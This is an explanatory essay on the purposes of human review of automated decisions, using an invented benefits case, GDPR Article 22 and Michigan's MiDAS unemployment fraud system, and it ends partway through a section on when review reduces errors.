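# What human oversight of automated decisions is for: error correction, justification, dignity and accountability

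## What a human reviewer can add to an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means placing a person in a process that software could complete alone. The software may be a short program that checks a database against a rule, or a statistical model that scores people by how closely they resemble past cases. Either counts as an automated decision system if it makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that someone uses to make one. The person placed in the process, called the human reviewer, may approve the output, change it, explain it or answer for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) puts the number of government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions at more than forty. Such rules seldom specify what the reviewer should contribute.

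### A benefits case

In an invented case, a benefits office pays income support to a woman who works part-time. Every month the office's software compares the earnings she has declared with the figures her employer reports. In April it finds that she earned over the limit and recommends stopping her payments. An official must approve the recommendation before it takes effect, and he has ninety more to review that day. His screen shows her name, the two earnings figures, a code for undeclared income and two buttons.

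The April figure is high because the employer's payroll system broke down in March and the firm paid two months' wages at once. The woman has explained this in a letter, and her file contains a scan of it.

The official would not catch the mistake from his screen, because the April figure there is accurate. Comparing the two numbers in front of him would only confirm that the software subtracted correctly. To see the double payment, he would have to open the payslips and the letter, which are a few clicks away.

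In this version, he could easily tell her why her payments are stopping. Her April earnings exceeded the limit, and she can check that and dispute it. But if the office had used a model that gave her a fraud score of 0.83 from two hundred variables, he might know the score but not the reasons for it.

A reviewer could reach the right decision from a person's payslips without noticing that she had also written a letter. Attending to her situation would mean reading the letter and perhaps phoning her, though the reviewer could do both and still reach the wrong decision.

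The official who reviews a decision may or may not have to answer for the outcome. If the office wrongly stops a claimant's money and she falls behind on her rent, somebody ought to explain the mistake and put it right. The official's name may be on the notice, but if the notice comes from "the Department", the official, his manager and the software vendor can each blame the others.

If there had been no payroll fault and she really had earned slightly too much, once, by covering shifts for a sick colleague, the software would have applied the rule correctly. However carefully the official checked the decision, he could make an exception only if he had the power to do so.

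It is hard to call a decision the reviewer's own, even though he pressed the button, if his manager questions anyone who refuses more than a handful of the system's proposals a week.

Human involvement in a decision can serve some purposes of oversight and not others, as four hypothetical officials in the same office illustrate. The first, a former auditor, opens the payslips on every file and catches nearly every mistake, but never speaks to a claimant. The second listens to claimants for half an hour at a time and has no power to change anything. The third approves files all day without reading them, but the law names him as the decision-maker and a tribunal can make him account for what he signed. The fourth ignores the software, decides every file himself, and gets more of them wrong than the software would have.

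### The purposes

A purpose of oversight is what the reviewer is meant to contribute. Legal scholars have listed such purposes, and the six questions about the benefits official correspond to six of them.

One purpose of human oversight is error correction, which means making decisions more accurate than they would be if the system decided alone. A reviewer who finds some errors may also overturn correct proposals, so review serves this purpose only if the office gets more cases right with the reviewer than without.

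One purpose of human oversight is justification, which means giving the person affected reasons for the decision that she can understand and contest. "Your April earnings exceeded the limit" is such a reason, but "Your risk score was high" hardly is, since it gives her nothing specific to dispute.

As a purpose of oversight, dignity means treating the person affected as a person rather than as an object or a data record. At a minimum, someone in the benefits office would need to listen to and understand what the woman says about her circumstances.

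One purpose of human oversight is accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must explain the decision to the person affected or to a court, and bear some consequence if it was wrong. A name at the foot of a letter is a start, but it does little if nobody can require that person to answer for the decision.

Equity and mercy both depend on individualized judgment, which means deciding a case on its own facts, including those the rule or model leaves out. Equity corrects a general rule when it gives the wrong result in a case its makers did not foresee, such as when a woman exceeds an earnings limit because she covered another worker's shifts for a week. Mercy is treating someone less harshly than justice would permit or require. For example, an official might decline to reclaim money that the woman knew she should not have kept.

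Authorship, as a purpose of oversight, means ensuring that humans made a decision taken in the public's name, even if they made it carelessly. An article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, ties authorship to hearing the case. It cites the American case *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a matter must also decide it, and objects on that ground to courts where people merely gather data for machines. The same objection would apply to a benefits official who listens sympathetically for half an hour and then types his notes into software that makes the decision.

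### When better outcomes are the point, and when they are not

Some of these purposes are instrumental, meaning that the human reviewer is there because he improves outcomes. Others are non-instrumental, meaning that he matters even if he doesn't improve them. One way to tell them apart is to imagine software that makes no more mistakes than the office's best official. The office would then have no reason to keep the reviewer for error correction, but it would have as much reason as before to keep him for authorship, and for dignity too if dignity requires that a human hear the person affected.

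The other contributions can matter both for their effects and in themselves. Reasons help the woman spot the payroll fault, which is an instrumental benefit, but one might also hold that the office owes her reasons even when its decision is correct. An official who expects to answer for his decisions will probably take more care over them. A woman whose payments the office wrongly stopped may also be owed an answer from someone, whether or not expecting to give one made anybody more careful.

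Equity is harder to classify. An exception for the borrowed shifts seems to produce a better outcome than the rule would, which makes equity look instrumental, but it is not error correction in the usual sense because the software applied the rule correctly. An audit that measured accuracy by agreement with the rule would record the official's exception as a mistake. Anyone who wants to know whether he improves outcomes first has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

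Error rates can defeat an instrumental argument for the reviewer but not a non-instrumental one, though they do show how much harm the non-instrumental argument has to justify. Suppose the office keeps its official because it values human authorship of decisions, knowing that he wrongly stops thirty more payments a year than the software would. It then owes those thirty people an explanation of why human authorship justified the loss of their rent money. Nor is the value of human authorship evidence that the official catches mistakes, so an office that defends him on one ground should not assume that the other also holds.

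### Approval and veto

The official's position in the process is separate from his purpose. In this case, nothing happens until he approves. The office could instead let the software stop payments every Friday at midnight unless he objects beforehand. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) treat this as a difference in kind. They call a required approval a gate, and say it gives the human a constitutive role because no decision is issued unless he acts. With a veto window, which they call a switch, the system decides by default and the human has a corrective role, since he can intervene.

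If the official is off sick, the woman keeps her payments under the approval rule until someone gets to her file, but under the veto rule she loses them on Friday. An influential scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 nonetheless puts the two arrangements at adjacent levels, 5 and 6, as though the veto window were only slightly more automated.

A constitutive role guarantees very little about quality. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as constitutive however routine it becomes, so the official who clears ninety files without reading them holds that role as fully as the former auditor does. He is rubber-stamping, which means approving a system's output without forming his own judgment, and Baum and Laux deny that this is oversight. They reserve "human oversight" for a corrective role held by someone who is prepared for it and able to reduce risk,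 and they argue that such a person may protect people better than a perfunctory approver would. The ordinary usage is broader and counts both the approver and the holder of the veto as overseeing the software.

They also distinguish a reviewer's position from how he forms his judgment. Two officials may have the same approve button, but one works from the payslips while the other, after years on the job, has come to see claimants through the software's categories. The second official is less useful as an independent check, and the workflow diagram would not show the difference.

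The role that suits a reviewer depends partly on what the oversight is for. Suppose an official with a veto reads the woman's file carefully, finds the proposed decision correct and lets it stand. On Baum and Laux's account, his restraint makes no causal difference to that decision, but it still serves a purpose because he would have stopped a defective one. That is about as much as error correction could require. It is doubtful whether it also makes him an author of the decision, since the software would have issued the same one if he had been absent.

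Timing raises a similar problem. Baum and Laux count a person's role as corrective if they review batches of past decisions and adjust the system, or set its limits in advance. That reviewer might notice from the spring figures that payroll faults keep triggering false alarms. Next year's claimants would benefit, but the woman whose payments stopped in April would still have had no one to listen to her.

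### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal provision on human review is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to stop someone's income support would surely have such an effect.

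Under the exceptions in Article 22(2), an organisation may decide by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must itself lay down suitable safeguards. A public benefits office that removed its official would most likely rely on such a law, so the woman would have to look to that law, not Article 22(3), for her right to reach a human.

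Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, reads 22(1) as calling for human review before the final decision and 22(3) as calling for it afterwards, if the person asks. The earlier review resembles the constitutive role and the later one the corrective role. The fit with Baum and Laux's scheme is imperfect, because a review on request reopens a decision that has already taken effect, whereas their after-the-fact reviewer only changes how the system treats later cases.

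Lawyers dispute whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition or a right of the individual. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. Levitina reads it as a prohibition, which would require the office to put an official in the process whether or not anyone complains. If it is instead a right that the person has to invoke, the office may automate until that person objects.

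The word "solely" is also a problem, because an organisation might hope to escape Article 22 by hiring someone to approve decisions without reviewing them. European data protection regulators anticipated this, and Levitina reports that their guidelines require the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider information besides the software's output. The official who never opens the payslips would probably fail that test.

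The wording of Article 22 may change. The 21 May draft of the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a package of amendments to EU digital law, keeps the right in Article 22(1) and moves the safeguards from 22(3) to 22(2). It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* on 22 October 2026 that the Council had agreed its position, but that negotiations must wait for the European Parliament to settle its own. The 2016 wording remains in force until those negotiations finish.

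### Meaningful for what?

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since legislated to replace Article 22. Under the new text in the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The text does not define "meaningful". It directs attention to how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets a minister specify by regulation what does and does not count. (As of late January 2026 only the power to make such regulations was in force.)

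According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), policies consistently rule out rubber-stamping as meaningful oversight but provide no standard for judging whether any other form is meaningful.

One sensible standard for human oversight is how well it achieves its objectives. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines effectiveness this way and takes the main objective to be reducing risk. To reduce risk, the overseer needs the power to affect the system or its results, enough understanding of the risk to know what would reduce it, and the freedom to choose a course of action and carry it through.

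These conditions look about right for catching the payroll fault. But an official could meet all of them and promptly restore the woman's payments without giving her a reason or reading anything she wrote. He would pass a test of meaningful involvement designed for error correction while doing nothing for justification or dignity. Such a test sets the condition a reviewer's involvement must meet to serve a particular purpose, so a statute that requires meaningful involvement without naming the purpose leaves the condition unspecified. Any such requirement therefore raises the question of what must be shown for the reviewer's involvement to be meaningful when the purpose changes.

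## Published lists of purposes and what each purpose demands

Several writers have tried to list the purposes of human involvement in automated decisions. *Humans in the Loop*, by Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, has the longest list, with nine roles that a lawmaker might want a person to fill. They call the list illustrative, and it includes reasons they find distasteful as well as ones they admire.

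### Nine roles and whom they serve

The corrective role has three forms. In error correction, the person fixes factual mistakes, such as a false accusation of benefit fraud. In situational correction, the person adjusts a result that is sound for most people but wrong in a particular case. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if necessary. A doctor whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions should know to distrust the estimate. In bias correction, the person corrects prejudiced results, including some that fit the data well. Researchers had found facial recognition to be less accurate for Black women than for white men, which may be why lawmakers in the EU and Colorado wanted a person to verify its matches.

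A person in a resilience role takes over when the system breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive. A person in a justificatory role might tell a prisoner why the board refused him parole, so that he can accept the refusal or decide how to fight it. A society that values the dignitary role might keep human judges in charge of sentencing even if software could predict reoffending better.

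All of these can benefit the person affected, though a correct decision usually suits the institution too. The accountability role can serve either the person or the institution. A doctor with the final say over a program's recommendation can answer to a patient who is harmed. But an organisation can also give someone that role to take the blame, whom Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge". Such a person may become a moral crumple zone, shielding the people who designed or bought the system from blame.

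The stand-in role mostly serves the institution, which can point to the person's presence as proof that it has acted on the risks of automation. After a scandal over its software, a ministry might announce that an official now signs every decision, without asking what the signature changes. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in automated processes currently fill this role.

A person in a friction role is useful because people are slow. For instance, requiring a human to approve individual trades would curb high-frequency trading. Friction helps different people depending on what it slows down, and it would not help a claimant waiting for her first benefit payment.

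The "warm body" role exists to protect the reviewer's own job. Fighter pilots who insist that drones cannot replace them have an interest in keeping their jobs, whether or not they are right. Crootof and colleagues point out that the role puts the reviewer's interests ahead of those of the people the system affects, so a rule that saves doctors' jobs could injure patients.

Finally, a person in an interface role connects users to the software, as a tax adviser does when she enters a client's figures and explains the result. This helps the client and may also save the institution the cost of building something the client could use alone. The role is an edge case because someone who only enters data and reads out answers may have no part in the decision.

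### Which powers each role needs

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the human's role because different roles need different powers. A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify the result needs to understand how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A person kept only to absorb liability needs neither and only has to be present.

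In the benefits office, an official who can override a fraud score might use the payslips to correct it without being able to explain it. A helpline worker who understands the scoring model but cannot override the score could still explain it to a claimant. If the law required only that the human have authority to change the decision, the helpline worker would not qualify, even if the law's purpose was to get claimants an explanation.

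The claim about justification holds only for systems that someone can understand. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that some models are too complex to explain, and that a person who doesn't understand the basis for a recommendation can offer little more than a rationalisation after the fact. Any reasons of their own would be the reasons for the decision only if they had made it, which would require the power to decide that a justifier was supposed not to need. Someone without that power can therefore adequately explain a simple earnings check, but probably not an opaque fraud score.

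Similarly, only the liability sponge needs neither power nor insight. According to the same account, it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. These requirements are stricter than those for error correction, yet an organisation chart may show the properly accountable decision-maker and the sponge in the same box.

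Crootof and colleagues consider an automated truck that must carry an alert human at the wheel. The human could be there to take over in an emergency, to keep a driver in work, or to take the blame for a crash. A regulator who knew the purpose could decide whether to test the driver's reactions. Lawmakers who would rather not choose a purpose could require the manufacturer to say what it expects of the driver, with lighter scrutiny for a well-defended answer and fines for an evasive one. Crootof and colleagues doubt that many manufacturers would admit to wanting a "liability sponge", a human who is there to take the blame.

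The way an institution measures oversight can also assume a particular role for the overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful oversight, as opposed to a symbolic gesture, as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). Its checklist (EDPS, 2026) suggests error detection rate and override frequency as performance indicators. The checklist also asks for audit trails and decision logs, which help with accountability, but the two indicators suit an overseer whose role is to correct errors, and the helpline worker would score zero on overrides however well she explained things.

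### Where the human belongs and what they need to know

Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, Davidovic (2023), a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, considers human control at any point in a system's life, from its design and purchase to its use and its effects on people. She gives five purposes for that control and argues that the purpose determines both at which stage the human should be involved and what kind of explanation they need.

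If the purpose is safety and precision, humans should be involved wherever evidence shows that their involvement reduces harm. They might make the final decision, monitor the system, or only decide whether to deploy it. A defence against a swarm of drones, for example, may have to act too fast for anyone to review each shot. The explanation of how the system works can be modest. Some users only need to know how it commonly fails, so that they can tell when not to trust it. Someone responsible for moving it to a new setting may need to know about its training data, since a climate model, for example, can mislead if that data isn't relevant to the region where it is used.

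When the purpose is responsibility, Davidovic allows much more freedom about where to put the human. An institution can follow its existing chain of responsibility or even assign control arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear. But the person chosen probably needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief. Otherwise she might never be justified in using the system, and on some theories her ignorance would excuse her if the system did harm. This limits how arbitrary the assignment can be. For example, a procurement manager may be the clearest person to name, but he would first need to learn a good deal about the system.

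Davidovic discusses morality and dignity mainly in connection with weapons, and says that on most accounts a human must be the last link in the chain that leads to a death. She adds that people might have similar reasons to want a human to make end-of-life decisions or distribute social services, even where accuracy is not at stake. She doesn't say what explanation that human would need.

Davidovic treats democratic engagement and consent as one purpose, which moves control to the people affected. A prisoner might need to understand his risk score well enough to challenge it, which doesn't require an extra official in the parole office. The last purpose, institutional stability, may need only the appearance of control. A self-driving vehicle could carry a backup human who makes no measurable difference to safety but makes pedestrians more willing to trust the vehicle. Davidovic leaves open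 whether that is a good reason to have one.

Research on how people use explanations gives her argument some support. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, report findings that people tend to take an explanation as general evidence that a system is competent, without engaging with its content. An explanation can even raise their trust in a malfunctioning system. If so, an explanation that helps a claimant contest a decision might make the official less likely to catch the error in it, and an office would have reason to show the claimant and the official different things.

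### Accountability without responsibility

Davidovic puts responsibility and accountability under one heading but distinguishes them. She argues that accountability sometimes requires only that we know why a decision was A and not B, so that we can judge whether the reasons were fair or constitutional. Technology might be enough in those cases. Her example is LIME, a program that estimates which inputs mattered most to a model's output in a given case. Responsibility is different, because nobody can yet hold a machine responsible in any meaningful sense.

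She divides responsibility further. Legal responsibility can be forward-looking, as when the law makes a company liable in advance for whatever its system does, or backward-looking, as when a court punishes someone or orders a remedy. Moral responsibility may concern who deserves blame, but also who has made themselves liable to punishment or to harm in someone else's defence. Each kind might require a different person in a different place.

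Davidovic uses "responsibility" for what is usually called accountability, and "accountability" for something closer to justification. It is doubtful how much justification LIME can supply, since it only lists the inputs that influenced a result. It might show that a recent change of address raised a claimant's fraud score, but the claimant could reasonably ask why moving house should count against her, and the list would not explain that.

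She notes that under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, the owner of a system could count as the one in control and so be legally responsible for its malfunctions. A claimant could then sue the benefits office even if nobody had looked at her file. So if a lawmaker only wants to make somebody pay, a liability rule may work better than a human reviewer.

### Oversight as a route to fairness

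Corrêa and colleagues ask how human oversight is supposed to produce fairness. One of the three arguments they find in the literature is that people can correct biased software, as when police officers review an analysis of airline passenger records before deciding whether to investigate a traveller. Another is that oversight involves a person who, unlike a machine, can be held liable, such as a clinician who confirms a diagnosis. The threat of having to compensate a patient may make the clinician more careful, but it has no effect on software.

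The remaining argument concerns empathy. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who sees that a student keeps doing badly, talks to him and learns that he has been looking after his siblings. She can extend his deadlines, whereas a system that applied one standard to everyone would mark him down.

This combines two separate purposes. Talking to the student treats him as a person, whether or not anything changes, while extending the deadline serves equity. Corrêa and colleagues value empathy mainly because it can lead to fairer results. It might also lead to unfair ones, since another student with the same troubles who told nobody would get no extension. Corrêa and colleagues also describe fairness as involving consistent standards, and Crootof and colleagues warn that tailoring every decision to the individual gives up the benefit of treating like cases alike.

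### Overlaps and omissions

The table sets the three lists against the purposes of oversight introduced earlier.

| Purpose | Crootof and colleagues | Davidovic | Corrêa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Error and bias correction, resilience | Safety and precision | Correcting bias and error |
| Justification | Justificatory role | Part of accountability and of democratic engagement | Not a separate purpose |
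| Dignity | Dignitary role | Morality and dignity | Partly, as empathy |
| Accountability | Accountability role | Responsibility | Accountability |
| Equity | Situational correction | Not a separate purpose | Empathy |
| Mercy | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Authorship | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Other | Stand-in, friction, warm body, interface | Consent, institutional stability | None |

Mercy is missing, even from the example that seems close to it. The teacher thinks fairness requires a longer deadline, so she is not sparing the student anything he deserves. Democratic engagement comes closest to authorship, but it gives the people affected a say and does not require a human official to make the decision.

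Newer work both extends and shrinks these lists. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which is about systems that carry out tasks in many steps, traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the person prevents harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises serious actions. In machine learning, the person's responses become data for training the system, a role the older lists don't include. An official whose corrections train next year's software would be helping its developer and future claimants, but not necessarily the claimant in front of him. Wilson, Swana and colleagues maintain in *Humanwashing* (2026) that such learning loops are not designed to provide oversight.

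*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) instead defines oversight by a single goal, reducing risk sufficiently. It describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a human takes control when the system fails, much as in the resilience role. In error detection, the human spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy requires the human to intervene on the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, ideally so that human and system together do better than either would alone.

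Gaube and colleagues count degrading and unfair outcomes among the risks, so their definition is broader than it looks and could include dignity as protection against degrading treatment. But they judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. If the indignity lies in having no human decide, adding any human removes it, leaving no further reduction to measure.

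### Does dignity reduce to the other purposes?

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument from dignity. In the strong form, a human's involvement in itself makes a decision more humane, because a machine that decides something important about a person reduces her to her data. In the weak form, which they call "perhaps more palatable", the human protects the person's dignity by doing something for her, such as taking account of her circumstances or enabling her to contest the decision.

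Suppose the benefits office had software that read claimants' letters, recognised payroll faults, explained its decisions and reconsidered them when someone objected, all more reliably than the official. Anyone who holds the weak form would then have no complaint about the claimant's dignity, so on that view dignity reduces to other purposes, chiefly situational correction and justification, and needs no test of its own. Someone who holds the strong form would still complain, because no human was involved.

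But under the strong form, the human has to do very little. If being human is enough, an official who approves ninety files without reading them has respected ninety people. Crootof and colleagues observe that people in dignitary roles may merely rubber-stamp decisions. To rule that out, a defender of the strong form has to say what the human must do, and the more useful tasks she requires, the closer she comes to the weak form.

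An intermediate position is that a claimant might be owed the attention of someone who can understand what losing the money would mean for her. The official who reads nothing would not give her that attention, and neither would the excellent software, unless it could also understand her in the relevant sense. This position fits the idea of treating her as a person better than either form does. It also keeps dignity separate from the other purposes, but its defenders must explain why attention matters when it doesn't change the decision.

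### When one reviewer has several purposes

A doctor who checks a diagnosis may be there to catch mistakes, explain the result to the patient and be legally liable if it is wrong. Davidovic accepts that one demand for human control can have several purposes. Crootof and colleagues accept that people often fill several roles at once, and argue that lawmakers should then state all the main ones, because they may need balancing. An institution might accept less accurate decisions for the sake of dignity, or to have someone to blame. Crootof and colleagues think the first is debatable and the second probably wrong, but nobody can have that debate until the reason for involving a human is stated.

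They are also concerned that a stated purpose can hide another one. Professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to catch errors, and sometimes they are. But if errors are the problem, the law could require better software instead, and lawmakers who take the argument at face value may overlook that option.

This answers the charge that the lists are useless, but it helps less with balancing the purposes. A statute could name accuracy and dignity without saying how to trade one against the other. Lawmakers may also have left the purpose vague because they supported the same clause for different reasons. Asking the system's designers to state the purpose would avoid that disagreement, but it would let a company with an interest in the answer decide.

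Some purposes might be easier to serve if different people handle them. Baum and Laux worry that a person who is a necessary part of a process and must also oversee it can lose the critical distance that oversight needs. Among other remedies, they suggest layers, with one person watching individual decisions while others review the overall pattern or check compliance with the law. A benefits office could similarly have a caseworker hear claimants and explain decisions, an auditor look for errors, and a director answer to the tribunal. The woman whose employer paid her two months' wages at once would still need a caseworker who could reach someone able to restore her payments.

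## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: catching errors

The most common reason for having people oversee automated decisions is that the systems make mistakes, as Michigan's unemployment fraud system often did. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It could accuse a claimant of fraud, fine her and take the money from her wages without any staff member reading her file. The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. When it reviewed the cases, it withdrew most of the accusations, including thousands in which an investigator had taken part.

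### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The agency commissioned MiDAS when it was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit by five former claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the MiDAS software worked. The program had no way to distinguish lies from mistakes. It compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If she missed the deadline, the agency's rules treated her silence as proof that she had knowingly misled it.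 If she did answer, certain multiple-choice options also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even when she indicated elsewhere on the form that she had not meant to give false information.

MiDAS usually made these findings at night. It then sent notices demanding repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, had not answered her questionnaire, and the agency told her to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the software sent payment demands and intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency garnished their wages if the refunds didn't cover the debt.

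Many of these people had stopped drawing benefits a year or more earlier. Some had moved, and others no longer checked their accounts on the agency's website. Even a prompt appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts that Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. Three months later, the agency declared its findings against him "null and void".

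The system often relied on poor data. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes a fault in importing records that meant the $47 million system often accused people without all the information it needed. The agency also averaged wages over time when it didn't know which weeks someone had earned them in. Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, received a notice that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014. This averaging can make a person who worked one month and claimed benefits the next look as if she did both at once.

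In 2014 the agency established more than 26,000 cases of fraud, over five times its yearly average, as Michigan Public (2015) reported.

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended the averaging. It had also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. But it suggested having examiners review decisions proposed by MiDAS, rather than automating the process fully. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it, so even with human review, correcting the software would have been more trouble than going along with it.

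### What the recheck found

In a partial review in 2016, the state found no fraud in 93% of the cases it rechecked, all of which the computer had decided alone. This is the figure most often quoted about MiDAS, and Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it that December. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it rechecked.

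The agency finished its review in August 2017, and the final reversal rate was lower than the earlier 93%. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reviewed 40,195 cases that the computer had resolved and reversed 85% of the fraud findings. It also reversed 44% of another 22,589 cases, which the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. Comparing 93% with 44% would exaggerate the gap, because the 85% and 44% figures both come from the completed review.

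The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. Other reversals depended on what an employer could still prove. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on the cases with staff involvement, attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed that method, so the agency dropped the accusation unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people cleared this way may have been guilty. The 85% and 44% are therefore the rates at which the agency could not sustain its accusation of fraud. That is the relevant kind of error for someone facing a fourfold penalty, because the penalty was for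 fraud, not for being overpaid.

### Why the gap does not measure the investigators

The difference between 85 and 44 can't simply be credited to the investigators, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as ones that also included contact with the claimant. A claimant whom the agency reached probably differs from one whose questionnaire went to an old address and whom the agency found to have committed fraud by default. Findings against the claimants it reached might have held up better even if the investigators had contributed nothing.

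The review also left out the investigators' successes, because it covered only cases that had ended in a fraud penalty and not those in which an investigator had cleared the claimant. Suppose investigators received 10,000 flags of the same quality as the computer's other cases, with 8,500 wrong and 1,500 right, and never cleared a guilty person. For 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, they must have cleared about 7,320 of the 8,500 innocent claimants, or 86%. But the review would have produced the same figure if investigators had received better flags, only 44% of them wrong, and approved every one. We therefore can't tell from Michigan's numbers whether investigators caught most of the errors or none.

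The agency also excluded 4,955 cases that appeals had already resolved, which removed some of the claimants best able to show that the agency was wrong.

It is also unclear what "staff involvement" meant in practice. In the federal case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. But the system's log labeled each stage of the decision "batch", meaning automatic, and the stages had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed Pak's old handwritten answers into the system and opened the file. About four hours later, MiDAS closed it with a finding of fraud.

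Whatever the investigators contributed, 44% is a terrible failure rate, with roughly 9,900 findings of fraud failing even though a person had taken part in them. One reason is that staff could decide cases with the same rules the software used, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside every entry but one for the relevant period. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she says she no longer lived. She gave it a new address in December 2014, but it never sent the questionnaire again, and in January it issued another finding of fraud. She won a late appeal in 2017. An examiner free to ask whether she had seen the questions might have spared her the trouble, but one who checked only whether a reply had arrived would agree with MiDAS every time.

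The averaged wages are a similar case. If the agency's policy is to average, an investigator who follows it carefully will confirm the software's figure, because both apply the same mistaken rule.

### Settlements and reforms

Michigan responded by requiring more human involvement. In the federal suit *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and recheck its findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) adds that the settlement put into writing several practices the agency had adopted since 2015. Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, employers' wage records would have to show which week the money belonged to, and collection would wait while an appeal was pending. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) became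 Public Act 522 of 2016, and Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Compensation took longer. The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Bauserman and others sued for the further harm, which for some claimants had included foreclosure and bankruptcy. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited their class action to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015. In July 2022 it ruled, by four votes to three, that they could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution. The state announced a $20 million settlement that October (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022), and the Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by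 Court of Claims*, 2024). Carr puts the class at about 3,000 people, compared with the 49,910 covered by the agency's recheck.

The federal plaintiffs did worse. The trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of a class, and in 2023 a federal appeals court held that two agency supervisors were immune from the remaining claims against them. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the judges reasoned that these plaintiffs had received notices and had 30 days to protest before the findings became final, that the state took nothing from them until months or years later, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. Claims against two contractors were then still pending.

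A larger and more recent Michigan settlement, in *Saunders*, resolved a separate dispute over demands for repayment of benefits claimed since March 2020. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025) announced the $55 million settlement, in a case affecting more than 23,000 workers. The agency is also replacing its computer system. The tax half of the new system is running, and the agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update* schedules the benefits half for later in 2026.

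### When review reduces errors

The terms that the agency announced in 2017 specify who must look at a fraud case, but not how often that person has to be right. Working out what accuracy would be good enough requires three numbers.

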